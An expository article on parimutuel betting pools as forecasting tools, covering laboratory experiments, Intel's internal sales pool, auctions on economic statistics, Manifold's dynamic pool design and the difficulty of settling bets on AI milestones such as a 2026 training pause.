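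In the simpler setting, the prices best matched a model in which bettors work out each other's information from the odds. In the harder setting, models in which bettors use only their own clues fit better. Plott and colleagues attributed some of the lost information to bluffing and waiting. Many students held back even though the betting closed at a random moment, which should have discouraged waiting. Bettors also showed the usual longshot bias, putting too little money on the two most likely letters and too much on the other four.

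The original data are lost, so Kálovcová and Ortmann repeated the harder experiment with 109 students in nine sessions (*Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*, 2009). They measured the distance between two forecasts as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This distance is 0 for identical forecasts and 1 for forecasts that don't overlap.

| Forecast | Average distance from the full-information forecast |
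|---|---|
| Most accurate single student, before betting | 0.380 |
| Pool shares | 0.495 |
| Pool shares if all students had simply backed their own likeliest letter | 0.515 |
| Average of the students' beliefs before betting | 0.634 |

The pool was much closer to the full-information forecast than the average belief was, and Kálovcová and Ortmann conclude from this that it combined information. However, the third row suggests that most of this advantage would have arisen even if nobody had looked at the board. The pool was also still far from the full-information forecast. When all the clues together make one letter almost certain, a distance of 0.495 means that this letter has only about half the money.

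The students' bets followed the odds on the board more closely than their own clues. This tendency was stronger when the two conflicted and in the second half of each session. Such bets add little information to the pool, and its average distance from the full-information forecast hardly changed, at 0.489 in the last eight rounds.

### Rising prices and a second round

Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007), in *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, kept the six letters and the three clues but changed the rules to discourage bettors from waiting. Betting lasted two minutes, and the price of a ticket rose by one franc (of experimental money) per second, from 90 to 210. A ticket bought at the end cost more than twice as much as one bought at the start but paid no more.

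They also ran some rounds twice. After the first round closed, the students saw the final odds but not the winner, then bet again with the same clues and a separate pot. This comes close to a direct test of Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory, in which the longshot bias would disappear if people could change their bets after seeing the final odds.

| Letter's rank by pool share | Average share, first or only round | How often it won | Average share, second round | How often it won |
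|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 62.8% | 67.8% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| 2nd | 17.3% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| 3rd | 9.5% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 4th to 6th together | 10.4% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |

In the 90 first or only rounds, the three least popular letters attracted about three times as much money as their frequency of winning justified. In the 42 second rounds, the gap between a letter's share of the money and its frequency of winning was not statistically significant at any popularity rank. Axelrod and colleagues infer that people overbet longshots because they bet before the odds have settled, not for psychological reasons.

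The second half of that conclusion is too strong for a sample of 42 rounds. With a 6% share, the bottom three letters should have won two or three times, but they never did. If 6% were the true probability, 42 rounds without a win would happen about 7% of the time. The second round clearly helped the favourite but may have left some of the bias at the bottom.

The pool's favourite won 71% of the 48 rounds that were not part of a pair. A forecaster with all the clues would have picked the winner in 98% of them. The pool still did better than 96% of the students could have done alone. The other 4% had three matching clues and did at least as well as the pool at naming the winner.

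The favourite lost 12 of the 42 second rounds, and Axelrod and colleagues concede that "mirages and bubbles still occur from time to time." A mirage is a pool that settles confidently on the wrong answer, and an outsider reading the odds can't tell it from a correct one. Roust and Plott (2005) tried another two-stage pool in *The Design and Testing of Information Aggregation Mechanisms*. They report fewer mirages than in earlier designs and forecasts closer to the full-information forecast. They also report indicators of how far to trust each result.

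It is hard to say how much the new rules improved on the original ones. Bettors put significantly more money on the favourite than in Plott and colleagues' experiments, but that does not necessarily make a pool more accurate. The only significant gain in picking winners was that, after a second round, the winner was more often among the pool's top three.

Small samples are a problem for this whole line of research. It grew out of a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, which found that traders in a laboratory market could combine scattered information. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports a largely unsuccessful attempt to replicate the key findings with enough observations. The 2020 paper also reports robust evidence that prices incorporated information when the researchers combined features of the original markets differently. Laboratory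 markets can work, but success in one design is weak evidence that another will work.

### Bettors who also state their beliefs

Koessler and colleagues, whose laboratory pools showed that the longshot bias can arise even when the operator takes no cut, used a much simpler task. The computer picked one of two colours, and eight people took turns betting one unit each on which it was. Before betting, each person saw the earlier bets and a private clue that was right 75% of the time. Each group played 20 rounds.

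The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In one, people only bet. In another, eight observers watched the bets and stated the probability of each colour before every turn. In the third, the bettors themselves stated probabilities throughout the round. The researchers paid for these private estimates using a scoring rule like Brier's.

| Version | Available information captured | Average error of final pool share | Rounds with the correct favourite at 75% or less |
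|---|---|---|---|
| Betting only | 50% | 30 points | 88% |
| Observers state probabilities | 53% | 28 points | 69% |
| Bettors state probabilities | 68% | 21 points | 44% |

The second column compares the final shares with those that would have resulted if everyone had seen all the earlier clues. A pool that always stood at 50-50 would capture 0%. In every round, one colour (the "correct favourite") had a probability of at least 90% given all eight clues, and the errors in the third column are distances from that probability. With eight bets, a share can't be exactly 90%, but it can be 87.5%, so a share of 75% or less is a real mistake.

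People who bet without stating probabilities often backed the longshot against their own clue, presumably because the payout looked attractive. Having to write down how unlikely the longshot was almost eliminated such bets, and this was the main way stating probabilities helped.

The bettors' stated probabilities were better forecasts than the odds. At the end of a round, their average stated probability was 8 to 13 points from the full-information figure, depending on the group, while the pool share was off by 21. Observers, who could see the same bets but had no stake in the pool, were off by about 30 points. So betting seems to have made people think harder, but the pool share poorly reflected what they then believed.

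Healy and his co-authors (2010) found something similar for order-book markets. In laboratory groups with few traders and complex information, the market did worse than a poll that people answered repeatedly.

### Sales forecasts at Intel

The chip maker Intel has run the most ambitious field test. If Intel misjudges demand, it ends up with unsold stock or too few chips. An internal study found that the information customers gave its sales staff often became biased as it passed up through sales, marketing and planning. Intel started to look for a remedy in 2005. With academic partners, it developed a system in which employees who knew the products and markets could forecast anonymously and earn rewards for doing well.

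Jay Hopman of Intel described the pilots in a 2007 article, which Midas Oracle's *INTEL BUSINESS CASE* quotes at length. Participants invested in possible sales outcomes and saw how the whole group had invested. They had to choose between owning a small percentage of a likely outcome and a larger percentage of an unlikely one, as bettors in a racing pool do.

To see how such a pool produces a forecast, suppose employees have placed 1,000 tickets on four ranges for next month's sales, and the owners of tickets on the correct range will share a prize.

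| Sales | Tickets | Pool share | Part of the prize per winning ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 to 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 1.00% |
| 100,000 to 110,000 | 400 | 40% | 0.25% |
| 110,000 to 120,000 | 300 | 30% | 0.33% |
| 120,000 to 130,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.50% |

Weighting each range's midpoint by its share gives a forecast of 111,000. The pool implies a 20% chance of sales above 120,000, which a planner can use to decide how much spare stock to hold. An employee who thinks that chance is 30% has a reason to move tickets to the top range.

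Intel asked for forecasts of the same quantity over several future periods, which showed whether participants expected demand to rise or fall. After about 18 months, Hopman reported that these forecasts were at least as accurate as the official ones, with errors up to 20% smaller. The official forecasts were already within a few percent of actual sales, and a 20% improvement would reduce a 3% error to 2.4%. In the longest series, six of eight forecasts were within 2.7% of actual sales.

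The economist Robin Hanson welcomed the comparison but asked how many markets Intel had run and whether each group of forecasters could see the other's forecast. Hopman says the two forecasts weren't independent. If employees knew the official figure when they placed their tickets, some of the pool's accuracy came from the official forecasters. The test would then show that a pool can improve a good forecast, which is useful to Intel but less impressive than producing a good forecast from scratch.

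Gillen, Plott and Shum later analysed the field test in more detail. Their working paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), calls the forecasts very accurate at short horizons and reports that they beat Intel's official forecast 59% of the time. The abstract of the published version, *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017), says that the pool was "often" more accurate than the internal forecast and did especially well at short horizons and for direct sales channels. Forecasts for direct channels may have been better because employees who sell directly to a customer know more about what that customer will order.

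A rate of 59% is modestly above the 50% expected by chance, and it would take about 120 independent comparisons to put it two standard errors above. Forecasts of the same month's sales at different horizons tend to be wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. The rate also doesn't reflect the size of the errors, so a forecast that is closer 59% of the time can still be worse on average if its misses are large. Together with Hopman's figures, the 59% rate supports the view that Intel's pool was about as good as the official process and probably a little better.

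Some specialists objected to Intel calling its system a prediction market. They thought it was closer to a survey because participants didn't trade with each other. Bettors in a pool don't trade with each other either, so this doesn't make the system a worse test of pools. But the system had only some features of parimutuel betting, and it combined them with anonymity, rewards and regular feedback. Hopman credits those three features and the averaging of opinions for the results, but the field test can't show how much each contributed.

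### Auctions on economic statistics

In October 2002 Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank began holding pool auctions on economic statistics, such as the monthly change in American payroll jobs. Gürkaynak and Wolfers (2007), in *Macroeconomic Derivatives*, studied the first 153 statistics for which they had data, up to July 2005. Investors usually had an hour to bet, most often on the morning of the figure's release. They could bet that the figure would be above or below any of 10 to 20 thresholds.

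Unlike racetrack bettors, investors could set a limit and buy only if the final price was low enough. Everyone who bought a given contract still paid the same price, and the board showed interim prices throughout. Limits remove much of the risk of betting before the final price is known. They also allow more than one set of prices to be consistent with everyone's orders, so the banks used a program that chose the set with the most trade.

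The auction of 12 May 2005 covered April's growth in retail sales, excluding cars. The prices implied an average forecast of 0.72%, while economists in a survey had predicted an average of 0.5%. The actual figure was 1.07%. The auction prices had implied a 22% chance of a figure at least that high, which indicates how surprising the result was in a way that a survey average can't.

Gürkaynak and Wolfers compared all the auctions with this survey, which averaged about 30 forecasters. They expressed errors as multiples of the survey's typical error in earlier years.

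| Statistic | Number of releases | Average error, auctions | Average error, survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll jobs | 33 | 0.723 | 0.743 |
| Business confidence | 30 | 0.498 | 0.585 |
| Retail sales without cars | 26 | 0.919 | 0.972 |
| New unemployment claims | 64 | 0.645 | 0.665 |
| All | 153 | 0.680 | 0.719 |

The auctions were more accurate for all four statistics, but their overall error was only about 5% smaller than the survey's, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gürkaynak and Wolfers found stronger evidence for the auctions when they estimated which weights on the two forecasts would best have predicted the published figures. The auctions got a weight of 1.25 (standard error 0.29) and the survey got −0.24 (standard error 0.30), so the survey added nothing detectable to the auction forecast. Stock and bond prices also reacted to the gap between the published figure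 and the auction forecast, but responded little to the survey.

The auctions had an advantage in this comparison because they took place up to a week after the survey, so investors had seen more news. Adjusting for movements in share prices and bond yields during that week made little difference, but these are only a rough measure of what people had learned. So economists surveyed on the morning of the auction might have forecast just as well.

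Gürkaynak and Wolfers sorted 2,235 contracts by price and found no significant gap at any price level between the price and how often the contracts paid out, so these pools had no visible longshot bias. This result doesn't depend on the survey. The contracts covered only 153 published figures, however, so the effective sample is smaller than 2,235. Professional investors, limits on price and the short time before the result may all have helped prevent the bias.

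The pools were a poorer guide to which figures would be hard to predict. On average, the spread of probabilities was about right for three of the four statistics and too wide for business confidence. But unusually wide spreads did not reliably precede unusually large errors. There was also a hint that thinly traded markets do worse. The auctions on unemployment claims attracted the least trade, and they were the only ones whose errors Gürkaynak and Wolfers could have predicted from information available beforehand.

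### Conditions that the successful tests shared

In each of these tests, the bettors held relevant information. The researchers handed it out in the laboratory, Intel recruited employees who knew its products and markets, and the auctions drew professional investors. The Intel and laboratory pools also rewarded people for taking part. In Axelrod and colleagues' ten-person sessions, the students together could spend at most 45,000 francs in a round, and the researchers added 9,000 to the pot, which is a take of minus 20%. Kálovcová and Ortmann found in pilot sessions that students spent 78% of their money with such a bonus and 64% without it.

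The questions were also repeated. Laboratory groups played about 20 rounds in a session, Intel's employees forecast sales month after month, and unemployment claims came out every week. People could see how wrong they had been and adjust, and researchers could collect enough results to check the forecasts.

Bettors never waited long for the outcome. They learned it minutes after betting in the laboratory and usually the same day in the auctions. Intel's pool forecast best over short horizons.

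Finally, nobody could dispute who had won. The government revises payroll figures for years, so the banks settled every contract on the first published number, even though later revisions might show that a different range had been correct.

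## Can a pool with few bettors be made to forecast?

The laboratory pools had only about ten bettors each, but the researchers gave the bettors clues and money to bet with. A public pool on whether an AI model will pass a certain test could be just as small without either advantage. A single bet can move the price substantially in such a thin pool.

### How thin pools go wrong

Suppose twenty people each bet $1, and each independently has a 30% chance of backing yes. The yes share will average 30% over many such pools, but its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 10 percentage points. Yes would get 45% or more of the money in roughly one pool in nine. It would get 15% or less about equally often. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 230 bettors.

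Unequal bets make a forecast from a few bettors even less reliable. If a $500 pool has $150 on yes, one $100 bet on yes raises its share from 30% to 42%. A reader can't tell whether the bettor had inside knowledge or acted on a whim. In a $50,000 pool that also had 30% on yes, the same bet would raise the share by about a seventh of a percentage point.

With several outcomes, some may attract no money. If each of twenty bettors has a 5% chance of backing a particular outcome, it will have no backers 36% of the time, and its share of the pool will then be zero. In theory someone should notice and bet on it, since the only person to back the winning outcome collects the whole pot after the take. But that person would collect almost as much with a one-cent bet as with a $20 bet, so even a bettor who spots the mistake might barely correct it.

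### Seed money and free tickets

A sponsor can put money on every outcome before betting opens. Pennock calls this a seed wager, or an ante wager if the money comes from bettors' fees. This money keeps each outcome's share of the pool above zero and gives the first bettor something to win.

A seed also makes the price steadier, but mostly by mixing in the sponsor's own guess. If the sponsor of the twenty-person pool puts $5 on each side, the standard error falls to 7 points, but the average yes share rises from 30% to 37%. The random variation and this shift together produce a typical error of 9.5 points, hardly better than the 10 points without a seed. Splitting the seed 30-70 would reduce the typical error to 7 points, but the sponsor would need to know roughly what the pool was meant to estimate to choose that split.

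The seed pays informed bettors too. Suppose a sponsor puts $50 on yes and $50 on no, there is no take, and one bettor knows that yes has an 80% chance. This bettor maximizes expected profit by staking $50, which earns an average of $10 at the sponsor's expense. That raises the yes share of the pool to only 67%, because staking more would lower the payout on the money already bet. Five such bettors acting separately would raise it to 77%, but each would expect a profit of only about 80 cents. A seed of this size might therefore attract people who are already informed, but the profit would be too small to justify researching the question.

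The sponsor can add a bonus to the winners' payouts instead of backing outcomes. A $100 bonus on $500 of stakes works like a take of minus 20%. At a yes share of 30%, anyone who thinks the chance is above 25% should bet on yes, and anyone who thinks it is below 42% should bet on no, so there is no longer a range of beliefs at which nobody bets. But a person with no opinion can put 30 cents on yes and 70 cents on no and collect $1.20 whatever happens, so some of the bonus goes to people who contribute no information.

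Free tickets, like the ones Intel's employees placed, let people take part without risking their own money. The sponsor has to fund the prize. It also has to stop people from collecting tickets under several names, which is easier inside a company than on a public website.

The obvious sponsor is whoever needs the forecast. Charging bettors fees to fund the subsidy would bring back the take. Play money avoids this problem, and the blog Bayesian Investor pointed out in 2024 that subsidies cost the forecasting site Manifold nothing because they are in play money. But play money also gives people less reason to bet carefully, unless they care about prizes or reputation.

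### A pool whose prices rise

Seed money doesn't stop people from waiting until the last minute to bet. Pennock's remedy is the dynamic parimutuel market, in which bettors buy shares in an outcome. Each purchase raises the price of the next share in that outcome, so someone who buys before the crowd gets more shares per dollar. The winners divide the pot according to how many shares they own. Bettors can also sell their shares to each other before the result is known.

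Manifold, where users write their own questions and bet play money on them, originally ran on a version of this design. Grugett, in *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets’ Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system*, gives the formulas. If there are y yes shares and n no shares, the money in the pot is

C = √(y² + n²)

and the probability on display is

y² / (y² + n²).

The squares come from a break-even calculation. With this cost formula, a tiny purchase of yes costs y/C per share. If yes happens, the y shares split the pot, so each pays C/y. The purchase breaks even on average if the probability of yes is y/C divided by C/y, which is y²/C².

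A seed of $100 at 50% creates 70.71 yes shares and 70.71 no shares. If someone then bets $20 on yes, the pot grows to $120. The number of no shares doesn't change, so the number of yes shares, y, must rise to √(120² − 70.71²) = 96.95. The bettor receives the 26.24 new shares, and the displayed probability rises to 65%. In an ordinary pool with $50 on each side, the same bet would raise the fraction of money on yes to 58%.

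(Manifold at first counted an extra, imaginary $100 when selling shares, though not when paying winners. With that money included, the bet would have moved the price to only 59%. Manifold later dropped it.)

The bettor's payout still depends on what other people do next.

| After the $20 bet on yes | Displayed probability | First bettor's payout if yes happens |
|---|---|---|
| Betting stops | 65% | $32.48 |
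| Someone else bets $20 on yes | 74% | $30.41 |
| Someone else bets $20 on no | 48% | $37.89 |
| News comes out and people bet $587 on yes | 99% | $26.38 |

The second bettor on yes receives only $27.66 for the same $20, so betting early does earn more. A winning share is always worth at least $1 and never costs more than $1, so the first bettor gets at least $26.24 if yes happens. An ordinary pool protects early bettors less. If $587 arrived late, the first bettor would get back $21.52, a profit of only $1.52.

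Even so, late money in the dynamic pool cuts the first bettor's profit roughly in half. People who expect this will buy less, so the displayed probability will understate what they believe. Pennock avoided the problem by assuming that the current payout per share is the best guess of the final payout if the outcome happens. He couldn't prove this, and there is good reason to doubt it. If yes is the true answer, later news will tend to favour yes, people will buy more yes shares, and the payout per share will fall.

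Lin and Chen, in *Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets*, worked out how much a rational bettor would allow for this. If betting stays open until after the answer is known, latecomers will buy winning shares until each is worth about $1. A bettor who believes yes has an 80% chance therefore values a yes share at 80 cents and stops buying when the price reaches 80 cents. At that price, the displayed probability is 0.8², or 64%. The same bettor values a no share at 20 cents and would buy no only if the displayed probability were above 96%. Between 64% and 96%, this bettor doesn't trade, even though there is no take.

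Lin and Chen also found that dynamic pools give bettors more reason to mislead each other than some other designs do. A bettor who has good news about an outcome whose shares are cheap may buy fewer than the news justifies, so that the next bettor doesn't learn of it, buy shares too, and dilute the payout. This can be worthwhile even for someone who bets only once, who would have no reason to bluff on an order-book exchange or with a market maker based on a scoring rule.

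### Why Manifold changed its design

Kevin Zielnicki, a Manifold user, published a critique of the dynamic pool in February 2022. On 14 March Manifold awarded him 10,000 units of its play money for identifying problems that led it to change the mechanism. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, yes-or-no questions created after 15 March use a market maker with fixed payouts, so that 100 yes shares always pay 100 if the answer is yes.

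The site kept pool payouts for questions with several possible answers, and it advised question writers to close betting on them before the answer was known, to protect earlier bettors' profits. Yes-or-no questions no longer needed this precaution and could stay open until the result.

Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the replacement, also called Maniswap, with a simple version that starts from a stock of yes and no shares. When someone bets $20 on yes, the program adds 20 shares of each kind to its stock, then gives the bettor enough yes shares to return the product of the two stocks to its earlier value. If the stock was 100 of each, the bettor gets 36.67 yes shares and the probability rises to 59%. Later bets can't reduce the $36.67 those shares pay if yes wins. When news breaks, latecomers' winnings come from the sponsor's subsidy instead of the early bettors' profits.

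Manifold revisited the pool in two later notes. One adds limit orders, bets that go through only at a stated price or better. The other describes how to convert a pool to fixed payouts once enough money is in it. Each bettor would receive fixed-payout tokens worth exactly what their shares would have paid at that moment. In the example, the first bettor's 26.24 shares would become 32.48 yes tokens, each paying $1 if yes happens. The pool would have 120 yes tokens and 120 no tokens in total, and the $120 in the pot would cover either result. This is a sensible compromise because the pool would need no outside money to convert, and bettors would face dilution only while the pool was small.

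Both notes are undated, but the conversion note must be from after the 2022 change because it mentions Maniswap. Manifold doesn't seem to have put either note into practice. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a user's post from that October, describes yes-or-no questions as still running on Maniswap. A developer reference on skills.sh lists the dynamic pool only as a legacy mechanism for older questions. The design is still in use elsewhere, for example on 9lives, a cryptocurrency platform that offers it as a way around the shortage of counterparties on order books.

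### The Tech Buzz Game

The largest published test of a dynamic pool is the Tech Buzz Game, which Yahoo and the publisher O'Reilly Media launched in March 2005. Players used fantasy money to predict how Yahoo searches would divide among rival technologies, such as the Xbox, Nintendo and PlayStation consoles. Chen, Pennock and Kasturi analysed the results in *An Empirical Study of Dynamic Pari-mutuel Markets*.

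The game began with another price formula from Pennock's paper, which kept prices in proportion to the money bet on each technology. In the second week, players found they could profit from it without risk, and some markets' prices collapsed towards zero. The organisers paused the game and reopened it on 1 April with essentially the formula that Manifold later used.

When the contest closed in July, the prices were within 10 percentage points of the correct search share for 162 of the 305 technologies, and off by 50 points or more for 21. This accuracy isn't impressive, because players could see the current search shares throughout. The final shares covered the previous seven days, so the answer was largely visible by the close. An error below 10 points was also easy to achieve for the 80 technologies whose search share averaged less than 1%. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the prices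 beat a forecast that simply repeated the latest search shares.

Their analysis of a second phase of the game is more encouraging. The actual search share tended to rise over the following weeks when the price implied a share higher than the current one, and to fall when it implied a lower one. Part of this could be searches returning to normal after an unusual week, which would produce the same pattern even if the prices contained no information.

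The game also had many traders, with 4,819 human players in its first phase and 100 programs that traded at random to create activity. The programs made nearly 90% of the trades and lost an average of $11,615 each in fantasy money, in effect giving the humans a large subsidy.

The subsidy was also easy to abuse. Every account started with $10,000, and only the three most profitable players won prizes, so people opened extra accounts and moved the money into one. Chen and colleagues identified 175 players who appeared to do this. They made an average profit of $68,567, while the other humans lost an average of $661.

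### Auctions with limit prices

In a parimutuel auction, like those that Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank held on economic statistics, bettors can set the highest price they will pay, and a program calculates which orders to fill.

Limits alone don't help if there are too few orders. If one person offers 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 on yes and another offers 50 cents for one that pays $1 on no, the organiser would collect 90 cents and have to pay out $1. An organiser who refuses all risk fills neither order, and the yes price could be anything from 40 to 50 cents.

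*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (Agrawal, Delage and colleagues, 2009) starts with an organiser who fills orders to maximise the worst possible result. It then adds a term that makes the organiser willing to risk some money, which lets the organiser quote a price for every order, including the first. The resulting optimisation problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution efficiently.

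The extra term determines how prices respond to bets. One choice of term produces the logarithmic market scoring rule, Robin Hanson's formula for automated market makers. Agrawal and colleagues proved that every market maker that uses a proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest forecasts, as Brier's does) fits their framework. The auction and Hanson's market maker therefore belong to the same framework, though they look very different to a bettor.

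Hanson's rule replaces the dynamic pool's cost formula with

C = b log(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where b sets how much money it takes to move the price. If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, so a limit of $100 means setting b to about 144.

The table compares the designs, each with a $100 seed at 50% and no fees. The middle columns describe a lone bettor who knows that yes has an 80% chance and expects no further news before the close.

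| Design | Price after a $20 bet on yes | Where the informed bettor leaves the price | Informed bettor's expected profit | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pool | 58% | 67% | $10 | $50 |
| Dynamic pool | 65% | 72% | $7 | $29 |
| Simple version of Maniswap | 59% | 80% | $20 | $100 |
| Logarithmic scoring rule | 56% | 80% | $28 | $100 |

In the dynamic pool, the informed bettor stops buying at 72% because buying more would dilute the shares they already hold. Small bets move this pool's price so much mainly because its sponsor risks so little. If the sponsor seeded the pool with $341, it would also have $100 at risk, and a $20 bet would move the price to only 55%. The size of the subsidy affects how far a small bet moves the price at least as much as the formula does.

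Agrawal and colleagues also showed that how bettors are charged affects whether they state their limits honestly. If bettors pay the final price for every contract, they can gain by understating what they are willing to pay. If they pay the going price for each small part of the order as the program fills it, they do best by stating their true limit, at least if they ignore how their bet will affect later ones. The paper's only evidence on performance is earlier simulations and the adoption of Hanson's rule by many online markets. That adoption shows that the rule is practical, but not that it forecasts well with twenty bettors.

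### Paying people for accuracy

A bet on yes reveals only that the bettor found yes good value. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, propose asking for more. Each person states a probability and a wager, and the group's money is then redistributed according to accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, each person's error is Brier's squared error on yes, and the net gain is

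wager × (average error of the group − own error)

with the average weighted by wagers.

Suppose the two people who believe 90% and 60% are each given $100. If the event happens, their errors are 0.01 and 0.16, the average is 0.085, and the second pays the first $7.50. If it doesn't happen, the first pays the second $22.50. Given their own beliefs, each expects to gain $4.50. The sponsor sees both probabilities and can average them, give more weight to whoever has the better record, or note that the two disagree.

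Under Lambert and colleagues' rule, participants do best by reporting their beliefs honestly, as long as those beliefs don't depend on what the others do. There are no odds to watch and no zero shares, people gain nothing by splitting a wager among several accounts, and two participants are enough. Lambert and colleagues proved that essentially no other rule combines these properties with a few other basic ones.

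Under this rule, nobody can win more than they wagered, and most people win or lose much less, so it would attract hardly anyone who bets for excitement. The group's gains and losses also cancel out, so people who expect the others to be well informed may stay away unless a sponsor adds money. If people learn from each other, honest answers are no longer quite optimal. Lambert and colleagues show that the resulting bias disappears as each person's share of the total money becomes small, so it is likely to be largest in pools with few bettors.

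The case for the rule is mainly mathematical, but laboratory pools run by Koessler and colleagues provide some indirect support. In those pools, bettors' stated probabilities were better forecasts than the pool shares.

A small group's stated probabilities can also be steadier than its bets. If twenty people's estimates typically miss by 15 points in unrelated directions, their average has a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 10 points for the twenty yes-or-no bets. But if the same misleading article makes everyone's estimate 10 points too high, the average will be 10 points too high however many people there are.

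None of these designs can correct an error that everyone shares, because they only make betting easier or reward people more for revealing what they already know. A large enough subsidy might pay someone to gather new information. If the sponsor of a logarithmic market maker risked $10,000 instead of $100, the person who knew that yes had an 80% chance would expect to make about $2,800. That might cover the cost of running existing models on a similar test, but it wouldn't help if the answer depended on a model that nobody had started to train.

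## What goes wrong when the question is an AI milestone?

Nobody seems to have run a conventional parimutuel pool on an AI milestone for real money. The closest example is Manifold's old dynamic pool, which used play money. But people do bet on AI at exchanges, where most of the problems come from the questions themselves, so a pool would have them too.

### Deciding who has won

The easiest AI questions to settle depend on a published number. One Kalshi contract pays if a model reaches a stated Elo score, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, by a stated date. Kalshi settles another contract, on the top AI developer, using a leaderboard by LMSys, a research group that asks people which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Anyone can look up the result, but the price is a forecast of what people will like in a chatbot, which is of little use to a company worried about dangerous capabilities.

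A precise contract can also depend on something other than the event bettors care about. Kalshi's *IMOAI* depends on the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, two contests for an AI that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on that year's problems. Both models were closed, and the AIMO grand prize is only for publicly shared ones, so a bettor could have been right about what AI could do without winning the bet.

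There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but an exchange can take bets on whether a company will announce it. Polymarket, for example, has taken bets on whether OpenAI would announce before 2027 that it had achieved AGI. Such a bet is fairly easy to settle, but a company might make the announcement early to impress investors, or never make it for fear of regulators.

If the wording is vague, the price reflects the chance that the operator will rule yes, which may differ from the chance of the event. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and the operator has a 4% chance of ruling yes if it doesn't happen. The chance of a yes ruling is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.8%, so over 40% of the price comes from possible misrulings. For an event with a 50% chance, the same risk would raise the price only to 52%. Vague wording therefore distorts forecasts of unlikely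 events the most, and these include most disasters.

Operators make mistakes even when the question is simple. The Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* describes how Kalshi wrongly settled some markets on the number of games that football teams would win. Kalshi at first refunded only what the correct bettors had paid, so someone who had bought a contract at 20 cents would have received 20 cents. Amid complaints online, it then paid them the full $1 per contract.

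A pool operator can also refund everyone, as John Morrissey did after the disputed election of 1876. This takes the profit from the people who were right, even though it looks fair. If well-informed bettors expect a refund whenever a result is controversial, they have less reason to bet on controversial questions.

### The market on a training pause

On 10 October 2026 the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, reported a price that Polymarket had posted on social media. The article told investors that 40% was far too high to ignore because the bettors had real money at risk. It didn't say how much money was at risk or give the rules for what counted as a pause, so readers can't judge how informative the price is.

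Seven weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as giving two main reasons: better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

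On that account, bets on an October pause should have lost, unless Polymarket's rules counted the decision itself as a pause. The training that Anthropic put off wasn't due to start until November. One outcome is weak evidence of whether 40% was a good forecast.

The announcement is harder to classify under an older contract. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" for safety reasons, or paused any other AI research. The current version runs until 1 January 2027, so the announcement could affect it.

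ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) calls the decision a delay, while StanislavKrym calls it a pause, and there is a reasonable case for each. The case for calling it a pause is that Anthropic held back a model for reasons most people would call safety, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that it was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. But a company can't pause a training run it hasn't started, and putting off one stage of a project doesn't stop its development.

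Other questions define a pause differently. Mantic's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* is a play-money market that copies a question from the forecasting site Metaculus. Mantic also lists a broader question about any major tech company. The table shows how each wording would apply to a six-week delay in training one model, ignoring the deadlines.

| Question | What counts as a pause | Would the delay count? |
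|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Pausing training or development of any model, or other AI research, for safety | Arguable |
| Metaculus | Announcing a pause of all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time | Probably not |
| Broader play-money question | Announcing a concrete step, such as delaying a product, mainly for safety | Probably |

Kalshi's full terms list the four companies and The New York Times as sources of evidence, but the summary shown to traders mentions only the newspaper. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* concludes that people are effectively betting on whether The New York Times will publish a certain kind of article. One Kalshi user commented that the question was "so weird" because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns.

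Comparing prices can sometimes reveal such problems. If Polymarket and Kalshi defined a pause the same way, a pause by any of four companies before January (Kalshi) would be at least as likely as a pause by Anthropic before November (Polymarket). A lower price on Kalshi on the same day would therefore show that the wordings differed or that at least one price was wrong.

### Money locked up for years

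Bettors on a distant milestone give up the interest they could earn elsewhere. At 4% a year, $1 grows to $1.217 in five years, so a dollar paid in five years is worth only 82.2 cents today. Locking up a stake for that long costs a bettor as much as a take of 17.8%. For an interest rate of r and a wait of t years, the equivalent take is

1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵗ.

This creates a range of beliefs at which nobody has a financial reason to bet, just as an ordinary take does.

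| Wait at 4% a year | Equivalent take | No-bet range at a 30% share | No-bet range at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8% | 27.2% to 31.2% | 6.4% to 10.4% |
| 2 years | 7.5% | 24.3% to 32.4% | 2.7% to 10.8% |
| 5 years | 17.8% | 14.8% to 36.5% | 0% to 12.2% |
| 10 years | 32.4% | 0% to 44.4% | 0% to 14.8% |

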